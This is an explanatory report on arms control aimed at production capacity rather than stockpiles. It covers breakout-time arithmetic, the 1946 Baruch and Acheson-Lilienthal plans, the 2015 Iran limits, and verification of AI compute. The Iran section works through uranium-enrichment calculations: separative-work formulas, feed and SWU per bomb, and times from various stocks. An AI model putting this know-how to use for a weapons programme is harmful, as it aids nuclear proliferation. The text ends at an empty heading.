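# Governing the Capacity to Produce Weapons and Dangerous AI, Rather Than Existing Stockpiles

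## Stockpiles, production capacity and warning time

Most arms control agreements count finished weapons, such as warheads or deployed missiles. A smaller group of agreements and proposals limits, monitors or takes over the plants, equipment, materials and skills that could produce weapons quickly. In recent years, researchers and some governments have applied the idea to the computer chips and trained models behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

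Regulating a factory that has made no weapons can make sense if it could produce them quickly. Suppose one state has hidden ten nuclear bombs, while its neighbour has none but runs civilian nuclear plants that could produce ten within a month of a government order. Under a treaty that only counts bombs, the hidden arsenal is a violation and the plants are legal, yet a month after the order the two states would hold equal arsenals. The month's delay matters only if other governments notice the order's effects early enough and can do something useful about it. If they can't, the state with the plants is, for practical purposes, a state with ten bombs.

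A stockpile consists of finished weapons or material ready to go into them. Production capacity is the plants, equipment, materials and skills that a state or company could use to make weapons or a dangerous AI capability. Latent capacity is production capacity that nobody is using for weapons. It is usually dual-use, meaning that it can serve both civilian and weapons purposes. For example, a centrifuge plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for a bomb.

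The line between stockpile and capacity blurs towards the end of production. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Levite and Dalton (2026), cites India and Pakistan in the 1990s, which needed only hours or days to assemble a bomb from parts they already had. Those parts belong with the stockpile. Levite and Dalton place the "nuclear threshold" earlier in production, and define it as the position of a state that could acquire a nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges states without nuclear weapons not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, but it does not define manufacture, and Levite and Dalton conclude that a state can reach the threshold while complying with the treaty.

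The capacity to build weapons is weak evidence of a plan to build them. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), an article in the Texas National Security Review, points out that many countries have some latent nuclear capacity and show no sign of wanting a bomb. Its main case is Iran, which hoped that being close to a bomb would deter attack. The article argues that Iran's programme invited attack instead, and Israel and the United States struck it in June 2025. Latent capacity can therefore endanger the state that holds it as well as its neighbours, so both have reason to want a credible way to show that the capacity is idle.

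### The arithmetic

Breakout time is the time from a decision to produce until the first militarily significant amount exists. For nuclear weapons, that amount is enough fissile material (the highly enriched uranium or plutonium at the core) for one bomb. Roughly:

breakout time = (amount needed − amount existing stock supplies) ÷ production rate

Nuclear analysts generally take the amount of material needed for a bomb to be the "significant quantity" defined by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. This is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, and it allows for losses in manufacture.

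A breakout time is long or short only by comparison with two others. Detection time is how long outsiders take to establish that production has begun, and response time is how long they then need to stop it or cancel its benefit. A regime works if:

breakout time > detection time + response time

Warning time is the part of the breakout time left after detection, so the condition means that warning time must exceed response time. Arms negotiators used this standard well before anyone applied it to Iran. In the 1980s the US negotiator Paul Nitze, quoted in the New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, called verification effective if it caught a militarily significant violation in time to deny the violator the benefit. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes past US use of much the same test.

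In a hypothetical case, a state needs 120 kg of some material for its first weapon. It has none in store, and its one declared plant could make 10 kg a month, so its breakout time is twelve months. Inspectors visit every three months and need another month to analyse their samples. In the worst case, the state starts production the day after a visit, and the inspectors find out four months later. Other governments then need six months to agree on sanctions and make them effective. Detection and response together take ten months, so the regime works with two months to spare.

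| Change to the invented case | Breakout time (months) | Detection + response (months) | Margin (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 4 + 6 = 10 | +2 |
| 40 kg already in store | 8 | 4 + 6 = 10 | −2 |
| Plant makes 20 kg a month | 6 | 4 + 6 = 10 | −4 |
| Inspectors visit every six months | 12 | 7 + 6 = 13 | −1 |
| Inspectors visit monthly | 12 | 2 + 6 = 8 | +4 |
| 40 kg in store, monthly visits | 8 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 0 |

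Any one of the three unfavourable changes is enough to break the regime. Monthly visits would save two months, but the 40 kg in store would take away four, so the original two-month margin would disappear and the response would take effect only as the state reached its 120 kg. Negotiators can also trade the physical limits against each other. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) notes that a larger permitted stock combined with fewer centrifuges can leave breakout time unchanged.

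The formula assumes a constant production rate, but a state in a hurry will add capacity. If the invented state has no plant and no stock but installs a new 10-kg-a-month production line at the start of every month, it makes 10 kg in the first month, 20 in the second, 30 in the third and 40 in the fourth, and passes 120 kg before the middle of the fifth. It gets there sooner than the state that started with a working plant. *Coming Up Short*, a blog post that applies a deliberately crude model to Iran, similarly estimates that a deal removing every centrifuge and all enriched uranium would still leave the country perhaps six or seven months from a bomb's worth of material, because it can now install better machines much faster than it could in 2015. That estimate assumes Iran has the machines on hand, and outsiders do not know whether it does. Limits on installed equipment are therefore weak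 without some knowledge of what is in warehouses and what the equipment factories can make.

Stocks also differ in how much work they need before they can be used in a weapon. The IAEA estimates that a state with all the necessary facilities could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. Its estimates are one to three weeks for pure compounds such as oxides, one to three months for material still inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Under its traditional inspection criteria, the agency uses these conversion times to decide how quickly it must detect a diversion, so it checks the material closest to a weapon most often.

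### What the terms leave out

A state with enough material for a bomb still has to build the weapon. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) cites a leaked Israeli assessment from that year, which gave Iran six months to produce the material and about two years to build a weapon. Levite and Dalton explain that analysts nevertheless measure only the time needed to produce the material, because production is a bottleneck and is comparatively easy to observe and quantify. They also warn that this shortcut can mislead badly. The later steps take additional months, but the Arms Control Association says a state could hide them more easily than enrichment, so other governments may not be able to see what happens during that time. A control regime that counts on those months for warning is relying on the stage where detection takes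 longest.

Detection takes longer than the inspection schedule suggests. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards (the IAEA's accounting and inspection of nuclear material), estimated the delays in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, written as the 2015 deal with Iran neared completion. If Iran did not try to hide a breakout, inspectors would notice within about two weeks, and the agency's board would need one or two more weeks to act. If Iran did try to hide it, laboratory results from environmental samples would take at least two months, and a second round to confirm them would take another month. That would leave three or four months for a response, which Heinonen called extremely short.

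Whether a breakout time is too short depends on the planned response. Levite (2021), in *Can a Credible Nuclear Breakout Time With Iran Be Restored?*, held that a year gives diplomacy an adequate chance and three months a much smaller one. Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, had argued during the original negotiations that the United States could launch air strikes within days, so a breakout time of six, twelve or twenty-four months made little practical difference. It added that Iran's breakout time had been under six months for four years without Iran rushing to build a bomb. Both positions compare breakout time with response time, but they assume different responses. If bombing is acceptable, a breakout time of weeks may be enough. A longer one leaves time to try other measures first, which is most of what a government gains when it makes concessions to lengthen it.

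### Breakout and sneak-out

The examples so far assume that production takes place at plants inspectors know about. In a sneak-out, a state produces at secret sites. This usually takes longer, because the state has to build and supply the site while hiding it, but detection time may grow by more. Suppose the invented state builds a hidden plant that makes 5 kg a month. The state needs twenty-four months to make its first weapon, twice as long as before, but if nobody finds the plant for thirty months, the warning time is minus six months.

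Past cases suggest that states are more likely to hide violations than to divert material openly. In *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, Acton (2014) counted six states that the IAEA had found in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden activities that they should have reported, and none had openly diverted declared material under inspection. Acton concluded that the United States should make concessions on centrifuge numbers in exchange for better means of finding secret sites. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a US scientific assessment, likewise set open breakout aside on the ground that it would itself give timely warning.

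Acton's count is good evidence of where states cheat, but weaker evidence that caps on declared plants matter little. States may have avoided declared plants because inspectors watched them and the limits left no quick way to a weapon there. Acton's own explanation is that the agency is too good at monitoring what states declare. North Korea, one of the six, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons, which is closer to an open breakout. There are also mixed routes. Heinonen describes a state that enriches uranium part of the way at a declared plant and finishes at a small secret one, and a "creep-out" in which a state lets its permitted stock drift upwards, a little over the limit each time.

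Better inspection rules have narrowed the gap. Baker (2023) found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The stronger system, which lets inspectors more readily follow up suspicions at other sites, has had no known major failure, though one could have gone undetected.

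### The tools a regime can use

Each of a regime's tools acts on a different term of the inequality. The most drastic is international ownership. The US plan that Bernard Baruch presented on 14 June 1946 would have entrusted all phases of atomic energy to an International Atomic Development Authority, according to SIPRI's *Verification*. A government that wanted to use one of the authority's plants for weapons would have had to seize it, which would have alerted other governments. Caps on equipment leave plants under national control but limit how fast they can produce, while caps on material limit the stock. The 2015 deal with Iran used both kinds of cap to keep the country about a year from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

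Declarations and inspections shorten detection time. A declaration is a state's or company's own report of the sites, materials or activities that a rule covers. Routine inspections are scheduled or randomly selected visits to declared sites, made without any accusation. Routine inspections do little against a sneak-out, so some regimes also provide for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to any site at the request of a state that suspects a violation.

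Controlling inputs also affects secret sites, since a hidden plant has to get its machines from somewhere. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, keeps one list of specifically nuclear goods and another of dual-use items that could make a major contribution to a bomb. Destruction removes both stockpiles and equipment, but not what engineers have learned, as Levite points out about Iran's centrifuge work. Breakout time after destruction is therefore the time needed to rebuild, which shrinks as experience grows.

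### How an AI model comes to exist

The AI models now under discussion are very large mathematical functions. A model's behaviour depends on numbers called weights, and there can be hundreds of billions of them or more. Developers set the weights by training the model, not by hand. They run it on enormous quantities of text and other data, measure how far its output is from the desired one, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. The number of arithmetic operations this takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations), is the model's training compute. Training the largest models occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Analysts often count such chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power.

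Training produces a file containing the model's weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, which means computing its output for a given input while the weights stay fixed. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to change what it does, usually for a tiny fraction of the original cost. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the file, which lets anyone with enough chips run or fine-tune it.

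In arms control terms, the chips, data centres, training data and engineers are production capacity, and the model weights are the stockpile. Unlike a warhead, a set of weights costs almost nothing to copy, so limiting the number of copies achieves little, and inspectors cannot recover the weights once strangers have downloaded them. The weights are also partly production capacity. Most of the work of making a dangerous specialised model has already gone into a general-purpose one, somewhat as most of the work of making bomb-grade uranium has already gone into reactor fuel, and fine-tuning supplies the rest. Chips still matter after training because they determine how many copies can run at once.

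*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses game theory to model a pause in AI development between two rival countries. In the model, the same chips can be used to serve customers, to research more capable models or to research safer ones. If a pause halts capability research while data centres keep growing, the capacity to resume that research in secret therefore grows too. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. Because compute doubles every six months, a secret effort would need only 8.6 months after a year of honest compliance, and 5.7 after two years. Monitoring that takes ten months to find cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

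The numbers are scenario assumptions, and Gan notes that a cheating follower in this example would overtake the paused leader but still not reach the final milestone first. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The shrinking window depends less on the particular figures, because it occurs wherever a rule freezes the use of capacity but lets the capacity grow.

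AI has its own version of sneak-out, using hidden data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, considers data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide. Smaller ones are easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 megawatts, while some 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, and it recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that, with chips tracked this way, a regime would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips could reach an unmonitored site afterwards.

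## The 1946 plan to put nuclear production under international ownership

The first detailed plan for controlling nuclear weapons dealt mainly with mines and factories. In January 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the United Nations had just created an Atomic Energy Commission to negotiate controls on them. To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson. Its five consultants included David Lilienthal, chairman of the federal Tennessee Valley Authority, who led them, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed that an international body should own every plant that could be used to make a bomb.

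### Why inspection would not be enough

Like most people who had thought about the problem, the consultants first imagined a treaty that would ban bombs, let each country run its own nuclear plants, and send inspectors to check that nobody misused them. After studying how such a system would work, they agreed unanimously that it offered "no prospect of security".

Their first reason was technical. Making nuclear power and making bombs involve most of the same steps, and use the same uranium mines and much the same reactors. An inspector at a national plant would therefore see lawful work and have to judge what the owner meant to do with the product. The owner's promise would be the only real assurance.

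Inspection would also be hard to staff. The consultants cited an estimate that a single gaseous diffusion plant, a type of enrichment plant then running at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, would need 300 inspectors if a government operated it. The inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists and perhaps even students were working. The consultants doubted that able scientists would take such a job, and compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined Prohibition squads. An agency that only policed would also fall behind the technology, because it could not search for factories that used a principle it did not know about. The consultants pointed out that no law of nature required enrichment plants to be as large or use as much power as those at Oak Ridge, and gas centrifuge plants later needed far less space and power.

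Their last reason for international ownership was that national ownership would create rivalry. If governments could own these plants, each would see its neighbour's as a head start on a bomb and want a reserve of its own. That suspicion would itself give them a motive to cheat. Inspection might make this worse, since every visit would imply doubt about the host's good faith.

These arguments are against relying on inspection alone. The consultants still called inspection a vital part of any system, but some of Acheson's committee thought they had played it down too much. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that James Conant and General Leslie Groves both raised this objection and that Conant insisted inspectors needed freedom of access.

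### Owning the dangerous activities

The consultants' remedy depended on sorting nuclear activities by whether they were dangerous. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, or turning that material into a weapon. The dangerous activities were therefore mining and refining uranium, enriching it, making and extracting plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Each counted as dangerous even though a country would also need the others to build a bomb.

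The consultants classed the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and the running of small research reactors as safe. With less confidence, they also included power reactors that burned "denatured" fuel. Denaturing means mixing bomb material with another isotope (a chemically identical form of the same element) that makes it much less suitable for weapons but leaves it usable as fuel. Only dangerous plants could make this fuel, so the consultants expected about half of any large nuclear power industry to be an international monopoly.

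Under the plan, an Atomic Development Authority within the United Nations would control the world's uranium, own and run the dangerous plants, and lease denatured fuel to governments for use in the safe ones. It would also do its own research, so that its staff understood the field at least as well as anyone trying to deceive them. Its engineers would inspect national reactors while visiting to give technical advice. As the technology changed, the Authority would revise which activities it classed as safe or dangerous.

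International ownership would have changed what an inspector had to prove. Under a treaty that only banned bombs, a national uranium mine would be legal, and evidence of a violation might come only when someone misused the ore. Under the plan, any uranium mine that the Authority did not run would be illegal, whatever its owner intended. The consultants called this a "red light". In the inequality above, detection time would no longer include the months spent arguing about intent, and inspectors could detect a violation at the mine instead of near the end of production.

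The consultants admitted that camouflage could make any one secret site much harder to find, but thought the whole effort from mine to bomb was too large to conceal. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to grant access. This resembled the later challenge inspection, except that the request would come from the Authority instead of a rival state.

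The plan also addressed the risk that a government would seize the plants on its territory. In 1946 the large plants were all in the United States, so other countries' safety depended on American intentions. The consultants did not expect United Nations guards to hold off a national army. They wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stocks among countries until they reached a "strategic balance", so that if one government seized the plants within its borders, others could do the same. The plan would therefore have given some countries production capacity they did not yet have. Its security depended on the major powers all being about equally close to building a bomb.

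### How much warning a seizure would give

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (full text at Famous Trials), the consultants estimated that whoever seized a plant would need "a year or more" to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war. They deliberately designed the plan to create this delay. The Authority would hold no bombs, keep its stocks of bomb-grade material small, and denature what it could, so the seizer would still have to produce the material and build the weapons. Wu quotes one member of the group imagining such a seizure. The ruler of "Ruritania" sends soldiers to expel the Authority's staff and needs about a year to make a bomb. Before it is ready, the other members go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the plant.

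Denaturing soon looked like a less reliable way to delay bomb-making. In a statement published as the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer, estimated that a country would need one to three years to build separation plants and recover enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only months if it already had the plants. They concluded that nobody should count on even a year without good assurance that no such plants existed. Wu noted in 1972 that denaturing had still not been demonstrated in practice.

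Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the American plan at the United Nations, was more pessimistic than the consultants. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that a seizure might lead to a first bomb in twelve months, and perhaps much sooner if there had been secret preparation.

| Starting point | Estimated time | Result | Source |
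|---|---|---|---|
| No plants or prior work | Several years | One bomb | Atomic Archive |
| Fuel diverted from one "safe" power reactor | Two to three years | A few bombs | Barnard and colleagues |
| Denatured material, separation plants not yet built | One to three years | A significant number of bombs | State Department |
| Denatured material, separation plants ready | Some months | Significant production | State Department |
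| Seized Authority plant | A year or more | Enough bombs to affect a war | Famous Trials |
| Seized Authority plant | Twelve months, or much less after secret preparation | One bomb | Atomic Archive |

Estimates of how soon a country could have a bomb after seizing the plants differ partly because they measure different things. Baruch counted the time to a single bomb, though he conceded that presumably no country would start a war with only one. All the shorter figures assume hidden preparation, so the year of warning depended on whether the Authority could find secret plants.

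### Penalties without a veto

Baruch kept the Authority but made two important changes. The American proposal no longer required it to own the mines. Mining executives had lobbied against international ownership, and Baruch offered a looser "dominion" over raw materials, with controls that would vary from place to place. This weakened the warning signal, because finding a national mine would not be evidence of a violation where such mines were legal.

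Baruch's other change was to have the treaty fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He also wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to give up their right to veto penalties in these cases. He argued that the response had to be fast, because "the bomb does not wait upon debate." If the warning lasted only months, a government with a veto could use up that time by blocking the vote.

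Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed the idea as unworkable. They saw the plan as a warning system, and the consultants assumed that a serious violation would probably lead to war whatever the rules said. Their view seems stronger, because a vote authorizing war against a great power could not make anyone fight it. The United States itself was not ready to let others commit its forces. Commenting on a 1948 resolution, a Senate committee quoted by Wu said that all the great powers were unwilling to have their troops sent into action without their consent. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official who worked on the early arms control negotiations, thought that the veto dispute let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", without having to argue about the controls themselves.

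### Bombs first or plants first

Under the American plan, the controls had to be working before the United States stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had. Andrei Gromyko's reply for the Soviet Union on 19 June reversed that order. Gromyko (1946), *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, proposed that governments first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months of the agreement. Committees would then work out how to exchange scientific information and ensure compliance.

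The Americans had military and technical reasons for wanting controls in place before they gave up their bombs. By April 1946 the US Army had discharged nearly seven million people, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces. Vannevar Bush, a member of Acheson's committee, argued that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger. Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until the United States was sure that others could not arm. Also, a bomb's plutonium or uranium can be used in another bomb after its mechanism is destroyed, and a ban on bombs does not cover the plants that make this material. When the Soviet Union proposed in 1947 that the treaty require the destruction of all bombs, the American delegate replied that the real issue was control of the material inside them. The delegates also disagreed about what "destruction" meant.

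Soviet negotiators asked what assurance they had that the United States would ever destroy its bombs, but they were given no date. Acheson's covering letter to the consultants' report had explicitly left open when American production would stop, and in July 1946, soon after the talks began, the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini. The Authority's first job would be to survey and take control of uranium, so the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists and give up its own route to a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. The consultants had assured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position", an advantage that made the plan unattractive in Moscow.

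Either order required one side to accept a period of inferiority on trust. Under the American order, the United States would have kept its bombs while the Soviet Union's breakout time grew longer. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have given up its bombs, though not the plants that could make more, while Soviet work continued unseen. A schedule that matched each American concession to a Soviet one might have reduced this disadvantage, but the UN commission never drew one up because its members decided it was pointless to work out the stages before agreeing on the basic principles.

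The Soviet delegate, Gromyko, called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and an intrusion into countries' internal affairs. The Soviet Union would accept periodic inspections of declared plants, but not inspectors permanently stationed in the country. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported the commission's vote on 30 December, in which the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union vetoed the commission's reports in the Security Council in 1948, and the General Assembly suspended the commission's work in November 1949.

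By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, in August 1949. American estimates of how long this would take had ranged from five to twenty-five years, and Wu suggests these estimates encouraged Washington to think it could get control on its own terms. Wu also faults American officials for designing a workable plan without asking whether the Soviet Union could accept it. Even a better offer might have failed, and settling the quarrel over sequence would probably not have been enough. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, an introduction to Soviet documents, notes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing an agreement was possible or even desirable. American support was also conditional. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes from the episode that radical plans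 for control can win broad support that is nevertheless "tenuous and cynical".

### What survived

The plan's much more modest successor was President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which led to the creation of the IAEA in 1957. The agency inspects nuclear plants but does not own them. According to the US Energy Department's site history of Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants, it uses the methods the consultants had rejected. Acton's count of violators suggests that the consultants were too pessimistic about inspecting declared plants. But they were right that national ownership would leave many countries with latent capacity. Iran kept its enrichment plants even under the much stricter inspections it accepted in 2015.

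Parts of the ownership idea have come back on a smaller scale. Fear of losing reactor fuel gives a country a legitimate reason to build an enrichment plant, and a fuel bank weakens that reason by keeping a reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries whose normal supply fails. The IAEA owns one in Kazakhstan, which opened in 2017. In a multinational enrichment plant, several governments share ownership so that none can easily divert the product without its partners noticing. Some proposals for AI data centres that rival states would audit jointly rely on similar reasoning. The best-known multinational enrichment venture is Urenco, which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up under a treaty of 1970. Shared ownership did not stop the technology from spreading. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco and took centrifuge designs home,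 where they became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. Joining such arrangements is also voluntary, so building a new national enrichment plant is still not a violation in itself.

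## Iran: limiting enrichment to keep a bomb a year away

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to shrink its uranium industry in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, let a government that others distrusted keep its own enrichment plants under inspection, roughly the arrangement Acheson's consultants had rejected in 1946. The negotiators argued that if Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium were limited enough, it would need about a year to make the material for one bomb, and inspectors ought to notice long before the year was up.

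### How much work a bomb takes

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, and weapons designers want about 90%. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall, producing one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and another slightly poorer. One centrifuge does very little enrichment, so plants connect many of them in groups called cascades. A cascade produces a little enriched uranium and a lot of depleted uranium, called tails.

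The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much sorting this takes. Call the amounts of feed, product and tails F, P and W, and the fractions of uranium-235 in them xf, xp and xw. Since no uranium disappears along the way:

F = P × (xp − xw) ÷ (xf − xw)

W = F − P

The work is then:

SWU = P × V(xp) + W × V(xw) − F × V(xf)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as a batch becomes purer in either one. The formula therefore subtracts the purity that went into the plant from the purity that came out.

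The 25 kg of uranium-235 in a significant quantity corresponds to 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%. Suppose the plant starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails. It needs 6,062 kg of feed and discards 6,035 kg:

SWU = 27.8 × 1.758 + 6,035 × 5.771 − 6,062 × 4.869 ≈ 5,360

If the plant starts from uranium already at 60%, and leaves 20% in the tails, it needs only 48.6 kg of feed:

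SWU = 27.8 × 1.758 + 20.8 × 0.832 − 48.6 × 0.081 ≈ 62

Leaving 20% in the tails wastes uranium-235, but a state in a hurry might accept that. Even with 5% tails, it would need only about 86 SWU.

The table's last column shows how long Iran would need with 5,060 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges, each producing 1 SWU per year. The 2015 deal allowed Iran to enrich with that many. These are minimum times because the formula leaves out the time needed to rearrange the cascades and fill them with gas.

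| Starting material | Uranium-235 left in tails | Feed for one bomb (kg of uranium) | Work (SWU) | Time on 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.711% | 0.3% | 6,060 | 5,360 | 13 months |
| Reactor grade, 3.67% | 1% | 930 | 1,290 | 3 months |
| 20% | 5% | 160 | 260 | 19 days |
| 60% | 20% | 49 | 62 | 4 to 5 days |

The early steps of enrichment take much of the work because they remove most of the unwanted atoms. Natural uranium has about seven atoms of uranium-235 in every thousand. At 3.67%, those seven are among about 190 atoms, so the plant has already removed more than 800 others. At 60% they are among about twelve, and reaching 90% means removing about four more.

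A stockpile of enriched uranium therefore represents enrichment work already done. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Making that from natural uranium, with 0.3% tails, takes about 55,000 separative work units (SWU), or eleven years' output from 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges.

A treaty therefore has to limit stock and capacity together. If the 2015 deal had capped Iran's centrifuges at 5,060 and its enrichment at 3.67% but let it keep everything it made, the plant could have legally produced over a tonne of reactor-grade uranium in a year, enough feed for a bomb. Iran's breakout time would have fallen from thirteen months to three with no additional centrifuges. A cap on kilograms alone would also fail, because two hundred kilograms of uranium is a modest stock at 3.67% but more than a bomb's worth of feed at 20%.

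### How the 2015 limits add up to a year

The deal limited Iran's centrifuges, its stock of enriched uranium and its enrichment level. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, for ten years Iran could keep 6,104 IR-1 centrifuges installed and enrich uranium with 5,060 of them. For fifteen years it could enrich to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kg of the resulting gas. Before the deal, according to Olli Heinonen's Washington Institute fact sheet, it had 7.5 to 8 tonnes of similar gas and about 18,000 IR-1s, half of them running.

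Uranium makes up about two thirds of the weight of uranium hexafluoride, so 300 kg of the gas contains about 203 kg of uranium. Enriching that uranium to 3.67% takes about 940 SWU, which leaves about 4,420 SWU for a first bomb. Heinonen reported that Iran's IR-1s averaged between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them would supply between 3,800 and 5,060 SWU a year. At that rate, the breakout time would be ten and a half to fourteen months. The Obama administration estimated about twelve months, and the US director of national intelligence gave a similar estimate in January 2019, when Iran was still complying.

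Making a bomb from plutonium would have taken even longer. Iran agreed to modify an unfinished reactor at Arak so that it would produce less than a kilogram of weapons-usable plutonium a year, compared with the 8 kg that counts as a significant quantity. It also agreed not to separate plutonium from used fuel for fifteen years.

These calculations don't cover a secret plant, which US intelligence agencies thought was the more likely route to a bomb. The deal therefore had inspectors track what such a plant would need. They monitored Iran's production of rotor tubes and bellows, the hard-to-make moving parts of a centrifuge, for a planned twenty years. For a planned twenty-five years, they were also to account for all the uranium ore concentrate that Iran produced or bought. A secret plant starting from natural uranium would need about six tonnes of it for one bomb. To get it, Iran would have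 had to divert uranium that inspectors were tracking or run a secret mine and mill as well.

Iran also agreed to apply two general IAEA rules. The Additional Protocol gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to places a state has not declared. The deal added a procedure, lasting up to 24 days, for settling access requests that Iran contested. The second rule, modified Code 3.1, requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, rather than 180 days before nuclear material arrives, so inspectors have the whole construction period as warning. Once that rule applies, an undeclared building site is itself a violation, and inspectors need not prove what it is for. Acheson's consultants had wanted the same kind of "red light" at the uranium mine.

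The limits expired at different times, and critics complained that they would keep Iran a year from a bomb only for the first decade. Heinonen's technical concern was that Iran was developing better centrifuges. Its IR-2m was rated at 5 SWU a year, so a thousand of them could match all 5,060 IR-1s, and Iran hoped that newer designs would be ten to twenty times as good as the IR-1. A cap on the number of centrifuges limits enrichment less as the centrifuges improve, so the deal also restricted research on advanced centrifuges and how many Iran could deploy.

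### Why estimates disagreed

Critics disputed the one-year estimate before the deal was complete. Heinonen assumed that one bomb requires about 5,000 SWU and calculated that 6,500 IR-1 centrifuges, the number then in press reports, could produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb from natural uranium in about nine months, or in seven to eight if Iran kept 500 kg of low-enriched gas. He asked which assumptions Washington had used to reach a year. The final deal allowed fewer centrifuges and less gas, which closes much of the gap between the two estimates. The remaining range of ten and a half to fourteen months comes entirely from different assumptions about how well the IR-1 runs.

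Outsiders knew much more about the IR-1 centrifuge than about Iran's advanced models, which had no comparable operating history. Inspectors had reported the IR-1's output for more than a decade, and the United States had its own IR-1 cascade for testing its assumptions, according to the Arms Control Association, citing the New York Times. In June 2020, when Iran was running several hundred advanced centrifuges, published estimates of its breakout time ranged from three to six months.

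Analysts also differ over how much delay and waste to allow for. Before the interim deal of November 2013, Iran had more than 10,000 IR-1s running and about 200 kg of gas enriched to 20%. From that position, the formula gives two to three weeks to produce a bomb's worth of material, but the usual estimate was two to three months. The difference comes from judgements about how long Iran would take to rearrange cascades built to make reactor fuel, how many machines would break in the process, and how much uranium it would waste. Worst-case estimates allow little for these problems. An error of a few weeks mattered little when the estimate was a year, but when the formula gives only a few weeks, the allowances make up nearly the whole estimate.

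The Arms Control Association reported in 2020 that former US officials thought Iran would need about a year to build a weapon after the fuel was ready. Its later *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* gives months for a crude device and a year or more for a warhead that fits on a missile. Confusing the time to produce the fuel with the time to build a bomb makes a crisis look more urgent than it is. The association warned that this mistake could also help justify an attack, since it implies that Iran can no longer be stopped once the fuel exists.

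The association added that no state would break out for a single untested weapon, and that building several would take more material, more time and more luck in avoiding detection. This was a good argument in 2015, because with 5,060 IR-1s and only natural uranium left to feed them, Iran would have needed about another thirteen months for each further bomb. It is a poor argument for a state holding hundreds of kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs only a few more days to produce the next bomb's worth of material.

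### From a year to a few days

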